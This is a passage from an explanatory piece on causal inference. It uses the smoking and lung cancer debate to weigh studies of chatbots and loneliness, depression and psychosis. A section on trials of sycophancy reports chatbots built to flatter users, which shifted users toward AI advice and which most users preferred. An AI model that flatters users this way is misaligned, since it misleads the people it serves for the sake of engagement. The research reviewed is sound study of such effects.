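Now suppose that 60% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have X, so that it is six times as common among smokers.

| How much X multiplies the risk (*k*) | Apparent relative risk of smoking |
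|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.95 |

However dangerous X is, the apparent relative risk never reaches 6. If *k* is enormous, almost everyone who gets lung cancer has X, so smokers get it almost six times as often as nonsmokers because X is six times as common among them. If *k* is smaller, some people without X get lung cancer too, which brings the rates for smokers and nonsmokers closer together.

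To produce a ninefold risk on its own, another cause, X, would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Even if every smoker had X, at most one non-smoker in nine could have it. X would also have to multiply the risk of lung cancer at least nine times. If it multiplied the risk by less, smokers would have less than nine times the risk of non-smokers, even if every smoker and no non-smoker had X.

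Zwahlen notes that heavy smokers had about sixty times the risk of non-smokers, so X would have to be sixty times as common among them. It would also have to be less common among people who had quit, and least common among those who had quit long ago. The lower rates among light smokers and former smokers each add a condition that X has to meet, though Fisher had dismissed them as "only reiteration of the main association". *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes Cornfield and colleagues, who wrote that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

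The calculation did not prove that there was no hidden cause, and it did not account for other kinds of error, such as patients misremembering how much they smoked. But anyone who still believed in a hidden cause now had to name something that could be as common among smokers, and as rare among everyone else, as the calculation required.

### Twins who differ in smoking

Researchers can test Fisher's theory directly by studying pairs of identical twins in which only one twin smokes. If inherited genes explained the whole link, both twins would be equally likely to get lung cancer. Such a study was impossible in the 1950s because it requires records on a huge number of twins, since identical twins usually have the same smoking habits and lung cancer is rare.

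Hjelmborg and colleagues eventually did this in a 2017 paper, using the Nordic countries' twin and cancer registries. In identical pairs where only one twin had ever smoked, the smoker's rate of lung cancer was about five times the other twin's. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 14.0), but even at the lower end the smoker's rate is about double. The ratio was also about five in non-identical pairs. If shared genes had produced the link, it should have been much weaker in identical pairs than in non-identical ones.

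Still, Fisher was partly right, because geneticists have since found variants on chromosome 15 that are associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer. But each copy raises the odds of lung cancer by only about 30%, far less than the ninefold increase that a hidden cause would have to produce to explain the link.

### The E-value

Researchers now often summarize Cornfield's argument in a single number, the *E-value*, which *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) credits to VanderWeele and Ding (2017). The E-value is how strongly a confounder would need to be linked, at minimum, to both the exposure and the outcome to explain away a result completely.

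We can get it from the formula above. Suppose that X is *a* times as common among exposed people and multiplies the risk *b* times. X does the most to mislead us if every exposed person has it, so that p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 1 ÷ a. The formula then simplifies to:

largest false relative risk = (a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1)

*Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) applies this to Hammond and Horn's smoking data, which give a relative risk of 10.73 before any adjustment. Even if *a* and *b* were both 10.73, X could produce a false relative risk of at most 5.63. Smoking would still have to account for a relative risk of at least 10.73 ÷ 5.63 = 1.91. Cornfield's condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A factor just nine times as common among smokers could explain a ninefold risk only if almost nobody got lung cancer without it.

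To find the E-value, we set *a* and *b* equal and ask how large they must be to produce the whole relative risk (RR):

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a relative risk of 9, this is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. For 1.3, it is 1.3 + √0.39, or about 1.9. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also calculates it for the lower end of Hammond and Horn's confidence interval, 8.02, and gets 15.5, so chance makes little difference to the conclusion.

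| Link | Relative risk | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung cancer, in Cornfield's argument | 9 | 17.5 |
| Using AI several times a day and elevated psychosis risk, in Buck and Maheux's survey | about 1.8 | 3.0 |
| A weak link, for illustration | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Daily AI use and depression, in Perlis and colleagues' survey | about 1.2 | 1.7 |

Buck and Maheux reported that about 47% of the people who used AI several times a day were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of the other users. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the figure of 1.8.

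The table also helps resolve Fisher's puzzle about inhaling. In Doll and Hill's data, the odds of lung cancer among non-inhalers were only about 1.3 times those among inhalers, so a modest confounder, or confusion over what "inhaling" meant, could have produced the difference. Neither could have produced the fourteenfold odds ratio for smoking, so Fisher was wrong to suggest that anyone who accepted one association had to accept the other.

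### What could produce a weak link with chatbots

Loneliness is one familiar confounder for chatbots. Suppose that 40% of daily users and 20% of other people were lonely before they first used a chatbot, and that loneliness multiplies the risk of depression by 2.25. These numbers are invented but not extreme. By Cornfield's formula, the apparent relative risk would be (1 + 0.4 × 1.25) ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 1.25) = 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2, even if chatbots had no effect. The link in Perlis and colleagues' survey was the same size. They had already adjusted for age, income, education and other characteristics, so a confounder would have to produce a link this large even after those adjustments.

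Earlier depression could produce a weak link in the same way, because depression often comes back. Poor sleep could too, because people who lie awake have more time to talk to a chatbot, and sleep loss contributes to both depression and psychosis. Drug use could explain part of the link with psychosis if people who take drugs also use AI more. None of these could have produced the link between smoking and lung cancer.

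Hickey and Allen pointed out that regular insulin use is associated with diabetes, although insulin doesn't cause it. They thought cigarettes might similarly relieve some underlying deficiency. This was far-fetched for lung cancer, but plenty of people use chatbots because they feel bad and hope to feel better.

A low E-value doesn't mean that a link is false, however, because even a real effect has a low E-value if it is small. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) notes that the E-value is only a threshold and doesn't give the probability that a strong enough confounder exists. Confounding can also make something harmful look beneficial. According to *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science*, a confounder whose link with hormone therapy had an odds ratio of only 1.13 could have explained away the therapy's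 apparent protection against heart disease. Weak findings that chatbots relieve loneliness therefore need as much scrutiny as weak findings that they cause it.

### Ways to test a weak link

The Academy of Medical Sciences found that other kinds of research confirm most high-quality observational findings. The exceptions mainly involve exposures that people choose or shape for themselves, as they do with chatbots. Researchers have several ways to reduce this problem or at least detect it.

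Researchers could compare twins or siblings. Suppose a woman who talks to a companion app every night is depressed, and her identical twin, who has never used one, is not. The twins have the same genes and much the same childhood, so neither can explain the difference. But there must be some reason why only one of them downloaded the app, and if it was a divorce, that might explain the depression too. The twins may also affect each other. If the depressed sister leans on her twin, the twin's mood may get worse, and the comparison will understate any harm from the app. Pairs with the same habits can't contribute to the comparison. Only 9 of Slater's 53 identical pairs differed in their smoking, so a twin study of chatbots would need a large registry. Ordinary siblings are easier to find, but they share fewer genes and are usually different ages.

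Measuring people's mood, sleep and drug use before they start using a chatbot would help, because researchers could then compare users with non-users who started out in the same state. This is the main advantage of studies that follow people over time, which have so far had mixed results on loneliness. But the adjustment is only as good as the questionnaire. If the questionnaire in the example above missed a quarter of the lonely people, 14% of the daily users it classified as not lonely would actually be lonely, compared with 6% of the others. The daily users in this group would still seem to have a 10% higher risk of depression, about half of the original false link. People's circumstances can also change between the first questionnaire and the first conversation with a chatbot. Researchers will also have trouble finding people who have never used a chatbot, especially among the young.

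A *negative control exposure* is a kind of use that shouldn't cause the harm but attracts similar people, such as asking a chatbot for help with code. If people who use chatbots for programming are as depressed as people who use them for company, something other than companionship is probably responsible. In the Chinese student survey described earlier, programming had a slightly stronger link with depressive symptoms than companionship did, which is a good reason to doubt that companionship caused the symptoms. By contrast, Perlis and colleagues found a link for personal use but not for work or school. This makes general explanations less likely, such as depressed people using more technology of every kind. Loneliness could still explain the link, because it would lead people to seek company from a chatbot but not to write more code. Coding with a chatbot may also be harmful if it replaces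 conversations with colleagues.

Researchers can check for other causes by using a *negative control outcome*, which is something that chatbot use can't have affected, such as last year's loneliness among people who started this year. They repeat their usual analysis, with all its adjustments, but replace this year's loneliness with last year's. Any link they find must have another explanation. Suppose that 40% of new users are lonely now, compared with 20% of non-users, but that the figures a year ago were 35% and 20%. Most of the gap would then have existed before the new users started using chatbots.

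The earlier answers must come from a survey taken at the time, not from memory. Finding no problem in those answers is only partly reassuring. If someone's marriage ended in March and they downloaded a companion app in April, last year's answers would not show the problem.

Berkson's objection was an informal version of this test. He assumed that smoking couldn't cause most of the other diseases that smokers died of, so he took smoking's links to those diseases as a sign of bias. The test failed because his assumption was wrong. Researchers who choose sleep or physical health as a control outcome for chatbots could make the same mistake, since late-night conversations might affect both. Loneliness in the previous year is a safer choice, provided that nobody in the study was using a chatbot then.

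### A strong effect in a few people

Weak links shouldn't be dismissed too quickly, because an average can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose that chatbots make 5% of users five times as likely to become depressed and have no effect on the other 95%. If everyone starts with the same risk, the average relative risk is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2. Its E-value is only 1.7, so researchers could easily attribute the link to earlier loneliness and overlook serious harm to 5% of users.

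Benefits can hide the harm completely. If chatbots also reduced everyone else's risk by 21%, the average relative risk would be 0.95 × 0.79 + 0.05 × 5, which is almost exactly 1. A large, careful study would find no effect on depression, even though chatbots were helping most users a little and hurting a few badly.

The remedy is to study vulnerable people separately. A fivefold risk has an E-value of 9.5, so a confounder would have to be much stronger to explain the result in the vulnerable group than in the whole population. But researchers need to decide in advance who counts as vulnerable. If they divide users by age, sex, diagnosis and living situation until they have twenty groups, one of them will probably show a "significant" effect by chance. People with a history of psychiatric illness are an obvious choice, since most of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis was reportedly worsened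 by a chatbot had one. Researchers would also need a comparison group with similar histories, because people who have been ill before are more likely to become ill whether or not they use a chatbot.

Average results put some limit on how much harm could be hidden in a vulnerable group. If the overall relative risk is 1.2 and chatbots neither help nor harm anyone outside that group, the relative risk within it can be no higher than 2 if the group makes up 20% of users, 5 if it makes up 5%, and 21 if it makes up 1%.

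## Experiments and natural experiments

A randomized trial would have answered Fisher's doubts about hidden causes, including causes nobody had thought of, but no researcher has ever assigned people to smoke. By the time doctors suspected cigarettes strongly enough to want such a trial, it would have been unethical. It would also have required thousands of people to smoke or abstain on instruction for decades.

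### Trials of help with quitting

Researchers could ethically do the reverse and help some smokers quit. Starting in 1968, the British epidemiologists Geoffrey Rose and P. J. S. Hamilton recruited 1,445 middle-aged male smokers with a high risk of heart and lung disease. They assigned about half of them to talks with a doctor about giving up, while the rest received their normal care. The talks worked unusually well, and over the next ten years the advised men smoked roughly half as much as the others. After 20 years, the advised group had 7% fewer deaths overall, 13% fewer deaths from coronary disease and 11% fewer cases of lung cancer. With so few men, however, each of these differences could easily be due to chance.

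An 11% reduction seems small for a habit that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by ten or more. One reason is that some of the advised men kept smoking and some of the others quit on their own. Rose and Hamilton still had to compare all the men they had advised with all the men they hadn't, because if they had compared quitters with smokers, Fisher could have replied that men who manage to quit are born different.

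The Lung Health Study, a larger North American trial that began in 1986, shows how much this dilutes a result. It enrolled 5,887 smokers with early signs of lung damage and offered two thirds of them an intensive program with group sessions and nicotine gum. Five years later, 21.7% of the people in the program had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 5.4% of the others. Suppose that quitting halves a smoker's death rate, and call the rate for continuing smokers 1:

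- program group = 0.783 × 1 + 0.217 × 0.5 ≈ 0.89
- usual care = 0.946 × 1 + 0.054 × 0.5 ≈ 0.97

The program group would have only about 8% fewer deaths, even though each person who quit had cut their risk in half. After about 14 years, it actually had 15% fewer deaths, with a margin of error from 2% to 27%. Fisher's inherited trait can't explain this difference, because people were assigned to the program at random. But the result came out in 2005, 41 years after Luther Terry's report, and the verdict on smoking had not depended on a trial.

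### Doctors who quit first

British doctors provided a faster test. They read about the danger in medical journals, and many gave up cigarettes years before the public did. Between the mid-1950s and the early 1960s, the lung cancer death rate fell by 38% among male doctors but rose by 7% among all men in England and Wales.

A *natural experiment* is a change in exposure that researchers didn't arrange but can study almost as if they had. The doctors' quitting was one, and its results were hard to reconcile with Fisher's theory. The doctors who quit may have differed from those who didn't, but the profession as a whole had much the same genes as ten years earlier, so an inherited trait could not have made its death rate fall. The death rate rose among other men, so cleaner air or better treatment is also an unlikely explanation. The evidence was still weaker than a trial would have provided,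 because the doctors chose to quit and may have taken up healthier habits at the same time.

### Trials that give people a chatbot

Several teams have randomly assigned people to use an AI companion for a few minutes a day over a few weeks. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which reported the Reddit study of Replika users described earlier, argues that random assignment would be neither practical nor ethical. That is probably true for ten years of heavy use.

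Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants had to upload screenshots as proof. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, a measure of belonging and satisfaction with relationships. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

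Some participants thought that Replika had helped them. The more human the chatbot seemed, the more they credited it with improving their relationships. But these people's social health scores were no better than anyone else's, which is a good reason to be careful with studies that only ask users whether a chatbot has changed their lives. The trial was also small, with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other. The margin of error on a simple comparison is about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

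The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial at the university in which 296 first-semester students each spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although the researchers had tried to make it an ideal companion.

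The comparison somewhat favored the human. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, points out that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. A classmate can also become a friend or introduce the student to other people, but that is a real advantage of classmates. A harmless chatbot could therefore still leave a student worse off, because a student who talks to it instead of texting a classmate loses that benefit.

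Other trials have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which De Freitas co-wrote, had people talk to a companion chatbot every day for a week. Their loneliness score averaged 36.6 before a session and was about 7.6 points lower afterward, a larger improvement than people had expected. In related experiments that De Freitas summarizes, a companion relieved loneliness more than journaling or YouTube videos did, and about as much as a conversation with a stranger.

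This result and the Canadian one could both be correct, because a chatbot may relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it over several weeks. One trial measured how lonely people felt right after a chat, and the other measured whether they had become less lonely after two weeks. De Freitas describes the relief as acute rather than durable, because it did not build up from one session to the next.

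*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) did find a longer benefit in a trial of Flourish, an AI app designed to improve well-being, among students at several institutions. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, as one would expect when new students make friends, but faster among those assigned to the app. Positive feelings also improved, while negative feelings did not change. The comparison group got no app, so part of the benefit may have come from students expecting to feel better or from having a regular routine. Even if the app itself caused the whole benefit, the result does not necessarily extend to chatbots that were designed differently, such as ChatGPT or Replika.

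### Trials that compare kinds of chatbot

Several larger trials gave nearly everyone a chatbot and varied what it was like. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people were assigned to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The nine groups combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything the user liked). The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

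People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. This isn't an experimental result, because Fang and colleagues assigned the type of chatbot and a minimum time but let participants decide how much longer to talk. Average use ranged from one minute a day to almost 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who falls out with a friend in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and also end the month lonelier. To find out whether heavy use does damage, a trial would have to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

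An analysis can easily lose the advantage of random assignment, as happened in the first version of Fang and colleagues' paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. It adjusted for time spent with the chatbot and reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. But voice itself made people talk longer, 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day depending on the voice, compared with 4.4 for text. Six minutes a day is therefore typical for a voice user, but a text user who spends that long is unusually keen. If keen users tend to be lonelier, comparing voice and text users who both spend six minutes a day will make voice look protective even if it has no effect on loneliness. The later version reports no significant effects of the conditions.

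That first version also found that loneliness fell slightly in every group. Since all the participants used a chatbot, the season or the holidays could explain the fall just as well.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a warmer chatbot creates more attachment. They made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adjusting its internal workings. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user's life. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether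 the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People with a warm chatbot were also about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this gap widened over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the early stages of dependence, in which people want something more while enjoying it less.

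Attachment was highest with a moderately warm chatbot and lower with the warmest one, perhaps because people found its claims of feelings and experiences off-putting. With cigarettes, by contrast, more smoking brought more lung cancer at every level. But the "dose" here is how warm the chatbot was, not how much people used it, so this result doesn't suggest that heavy use is safer than moderate use. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to the warmth that produced the most attachment.

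None of this measurably affected people's health. The difference in emotional health between people who used warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05, and the difference in social health was 0.04. This is much more informative than a null result from a small trial, because it makes it unlikely that four weeks of extra warmth does an average person any noticeable good or harm. People who talked about personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. However, they did about as well as people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so talking about politics may have helped a little, rather than talking about personal matters doing harm. Kirk and colleagues can't be sure, because people weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

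The researchers also sorted people by how their feelings changed, and 23% showed what the paper calls signals of dependency. For every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one extra person fell into this group. To be included, a person only had to become sadder at the end of conversations while liking the chatbot less, which is not enough to diagnose dependence. Average sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access.

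### Trials of sycophancy

Sycophancy is the main suspected cause of AI-associated psychosis, and researchers can vary it in the same way. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, cite experiments in which a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people more extreme in their political views or less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. They ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Participants in three groups each had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a fourth group had none. The conversations were about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where a chatbot that always agrees could do the most damage.

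By the end, people who used the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. But they spent as much time with other people, and their mood was no worse. Of the trial's four main outcomes, only the preference for AI advice changed. The sycophantic version did not make people feel less understood by others, less humble about their opinions or more superior to the average person.

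The drop in satisfaction was one of the secondary results, so another team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on that finding. The drop is also a difference between two chatbots, so we can't tell from it whether the sycophantic one lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

If the effect is real, market pressure may make it worse. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions unlabeled, and 54.6% most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

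### Trials that take AI away

So many people already use chatbots that it may be more informative to take them away, as the smoking trials tried to do with cigarettes. Economists have done this with social media. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those users spent more time with friends and family, and their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. In a much larger experiment with about 35,000 people before the 2020 election, leaving Facebook improved mood by 0.06 standard deviations and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04.

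Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, applied the method to AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. The one-day block was included so that everyone would have some kind of break, which makes it a little harder for participants to guess which answers the researchers want.

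Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.028), enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People in this group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly, though an effect as small as Facebook's could easily have gone unnoticed among 625 people.

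This is the best experimental evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use can make people slightly lonelier, even when they aren't looking for company, but it has several weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and some may have made a special effort to see friends or expected to feel better. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71, which may be why 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the one-day group lost its more sociable members, those who stayed would look lonelier. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they tried to correct for this, but they could correct only for differences they had measured.

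The follow-up results are also slightly odd. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, even though usage logs showed no significant difference in how much the groups used ChatGPT. Perhaps people had formed new habits, such as calling a friend for advice. But only 442 people answered the follow-up survey, so the growth may be due to chance or to who replied.

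People with the oldest ChatGPT accounts benefited most from the break, whereas daily time on ChatGPT made no difference to the benefit. We would expect this if the harm built up slowly over the years. But account age was not randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from other people in many ways.

### What a few weeks cannot reveal

A four-week trial of cigarettes would have missed lung cancer but might well have detected cravings. Short chatbot trials can likewise detect attachment, a preference for AI advice and small changes in loneliness, but they can't show whether these effects later fade or lead to isolation or depression.

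The doses are also small. Participants in most of these trials talked to a chatbot for five or ten minutes a day, while the 13-year-old girl in London sometimes talked to one for five hours a night. Researchers also randomly assigned many participants to topics or chatbots they would not have picked. Someone who has designed their own character and talked to it for a year could be much more attached to it than anyone becomes to a chatbot in a paid study.

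Rare harms are out of reach altogether. At the usual rate of about 25 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, the 2,028 people in Kirk and colleagues' main trial would have had:

2,028 × 25 ÷ 100,000 × 4 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.04 cases in four weeks

Researchers would have to repeat the trial about 25 times to expect a single case. If the chatbot made psychosis five times as likely, they would still have to repeat it about five times. Volunteers for online studies are probably also healthier than the patients in the case reports, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign a sycophantic chatbot to someone who was becoming manic. Trials are more useful for testing remedies. A trial could offer heavy users help with cutting down, though the result would be diluted, as it was in the Lung Health Study.

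### When companies withdraw a chatbot

Companies sometimes change or remove a chatbot for millions of people overnight, which no trial could do. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay from its chatbots. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) quotes users who described their companions afterward as "cold," "hollow" and "lobotomized." When the Soulmate app shut down later that year, some users held digital funerals.

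OpenAI caused a similar reaction in August 2025 when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. It brought GPT-4o back as an option within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the nine days around the August replacement. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. These figures don't show how common such attachment is, because the posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag.

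De Freitas summarizes a study that compared Reddit posts from before and after each change. Both times, users' posts became more negative and used more language that suggested poor mental health, especially if the users had described the chatbot as someone they were attached to. The reaction was stronger among Replika users. In a survey, Replika users said they expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet.

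These studies are good evidence that some people become strongly attached to chatbots and suffer when a company takes them away, but they do not show that using the chatbot had harmed anyone. People grieve for friends who were good for them, and smokers can feel terrible for weeks after quitting, even though smoking was harming them. Distress right after losing a chatbot could likewise follow whether the chatbot had been good, bad or neutral for the user. To find out which, researchers would have to assess the same people again months later, when the grief had faded, and compare them with people who had kept their chatbot.

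### Difference-in-differences

Researchers usually make that comparison with *difference-in-differences*. Suppose a companion app shuts down in one country in the fall but stays open in the country next door. Researchers ask regular users in both countries whether they are lonely, once before the shutdown and again six months after it.

| | Lonely before | Lonely after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
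| App shut down | 40% | 41% | +1 point |
| App stayed open | 38% | 42% | +4 points |

Loneliness rose by 1 point in the first country, where the app shut down, and by 4 points next door, perhaps because of the winter. The estimated effect of the shutdown is therefore 1 − 4 = −3 points, so users were less lonely than they would have been if the app had stayed open. The comparison between British doctors and other men used the same reasoning.

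The two countries don't need to start at the same level of loneliness, but the method assumes that loneliness would have risen equally in both without the shutdown. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers can check whether loneliness followed the same trend in both countries in earlier years. A matching trend makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it. A recession that hit only one country during the six months would still bias the estimate.

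Yuan and colleagues used this method to study Replika users on Reddit. They compared these users with people who discussed ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films and cute animals. They matched users on their earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress. It is one of the few studies of this kind with outcomes close to mental health, though it measured them by using software to score the wording of posts, not by diagnosis.

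No outside event decided who would start using Replika, so this is a weaker natural experiment than a shutdown. Yuan and colleagues identified Replika users from posts written between January 2023 and February 2025, and Replika withdrew erotic roleplay in February 2023. For some users, the year after they took up Replika probably included the loss of the companion as they had known it, which people in the comparison groups did not experience. Some of the increase in grief, loneliness and suicidal language may therefore reflect that loss rather than the effect of using the app.

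### Age limits, blocks and outages

Rules about who can use a chatbot could provide cleaner tests. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that Character.AI pledged to stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by November 25, 2025. Researchers could compare changes in the mental health of 16- and 17-year-olds with changes among 18- and 19-year-olds, who kept their access.

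Studying the ban's effects would be difficult because some teenagers lie about their age or move to another app. The company also reduced the permitted hours in stages, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban*, so exposure did not stop on a single day. A bioethics professor warned in the same article that some young users might harm themselves when they lost access, so a study would have to look for early harm as well as later benefit.

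Medical records usually don't show who used the app, either. If 5% of 16- and 17-year-olds had been heavy users and the ban reduced depression among them by a fifth, depression in the whole age group would fall by only 1% (0.05 × 0.2). Researchers would do much better with a survey that had included questions about Character.AI before the ban.

When rules differ from place to place, researchers can compare outcomes under each rule, as they have with school phone bans. *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans* uses a national survey of about 11,500 teenagers a year from 2016 to 2025. It compares the 21 states that enforced a ban in the fall of 2025 with a group of other states, weighted so that their combined trend before the bans was similar. The paper calls its results preliminary because the bans are so recent. If some states restrict companion chatbots for minors and others don't,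 researchers could use the same survey and method to study those restrictions.

National blocks change access more abruptly, but they tend to be short, and people can get around them. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the block. Their study shows that a block can have measurable effects, but they did not measure health. Outages are even shorter. Researchers might be able to use an outage of a few hours to see whether calls to crisis lines rise or fall, but not to study isolation that takes years to develop.

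### The arrival of Facebook

The best model for a study of long-term harm uses a technology's arrival instead of its removal. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then admitted other American colleges a few at a time. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin collected the dates on which it reached several hundred colleges and combined them with an existing student health survey. This let them compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges still without it. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, and the effect was larger among students whose backgrounds already put them at risk.

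That is close to the 0.09 improvement that Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook. The agreement is more convincing than either study alone because the studies have different weaknesses. The people paid to quit Facebook knew they were in an experiment, but the students answering a routine health survey did not know it would be used to study Facebook. Facebook may have reached colleges in an order related to their students' mental health, but that could not have affected Allcott's trial.

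ChatGPT became available in most countries on the same day, so there is no equivalent list of arrival dates. Some later features spread unevenly. In April 2025, OpenAI began to let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, but at first only for paying customers outside the European Union, the United Kingdom and a few other countries. Researchers with suitable surveys of people with and without this feature could test whether it makes users more dependent on the chatbot or less lonely. They could not test the effect of ChatGPT itself, because both groups already had access to it.

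## Laboratory evidence and tests of the product

Researchers could not assign people to smoke, so they tested tar on mice. In 1953, Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and Adele Croninger collected tar from a smoking machine, dissolved it in acetone and painted it on the backs of 81 mice three times a week. Skin cancer developed in 44% of these mice, usually after more than a year, and in none of the mice painted with acetone alone.

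Fisher's idea of an inherited taste for cigarettes couldn't explain this result, because the researchers decided which mice got the tar. But they painted concentrated tar on the mice's backs, whereas smokers inhale smoke into their lungs. By 1964, attempts to give animals lung cancer by putting smoke or tar into their airways had almost all failed. The mouse experiment showed that tar can cause cancer, but not that smokers inhale enough of it to get cancer.

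The pathologist Oscar Auerbach and his colleagues examined thin slices of airway from autopsies of about 400 men, without knowing which slices came from smokers. Healthy airways are lined with cells that have cilia, tiny hairs that sweep out dirt. In smokers, many of these cells had lost their cilia, and abnormal cells had begun to replace them. The most severe changes, which looked like very early cancer, were absent in non-smokers and more common in heavy smokers than in light ones. Auerbach had found a plausible intermediate stage between starting to smoke and developing a tumor. But the smokers had chosen to smoke, so Fisher could still have argued that the same genes led them to smoke and caused the changes in their airways.

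Chemists looked for the harmful ingredient in cigarette smoke. By the mid-1950s they had found benzo[a]pyrene, which earlier researchers had isolated from coal tar and shown to cause cancer in animals. The smoke contained too little of it to account for all the tumors in the painted mice, so other ingredients had to contribute too.

The body converts benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke, into a compound that attaches to DNA. In 1996, Mikhail Denissenko, Gerd Pfeifer and colleagues exposed human cells to this compound and mapped where it attached to p53, a gene that normally stops damaged cells from multiplying. It attached most often at three places where the gene is commonly mutated in lung tumors.

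The Surgeon General's committee had concluded 32 years earlier that smoking causes lung cancer, without knowing which gene the smoke damaged. Likewise, researchers could show that chatbots cause depression without knowing what happens in the user's brain. A plausible mechanism doesn't prove cause and effect on its own. Hormone therapy improved women's cholesterol, so there was good reason to expect less heart disease, but the large trial described earlier found more heart disease.

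### Replies to psychotic prompts

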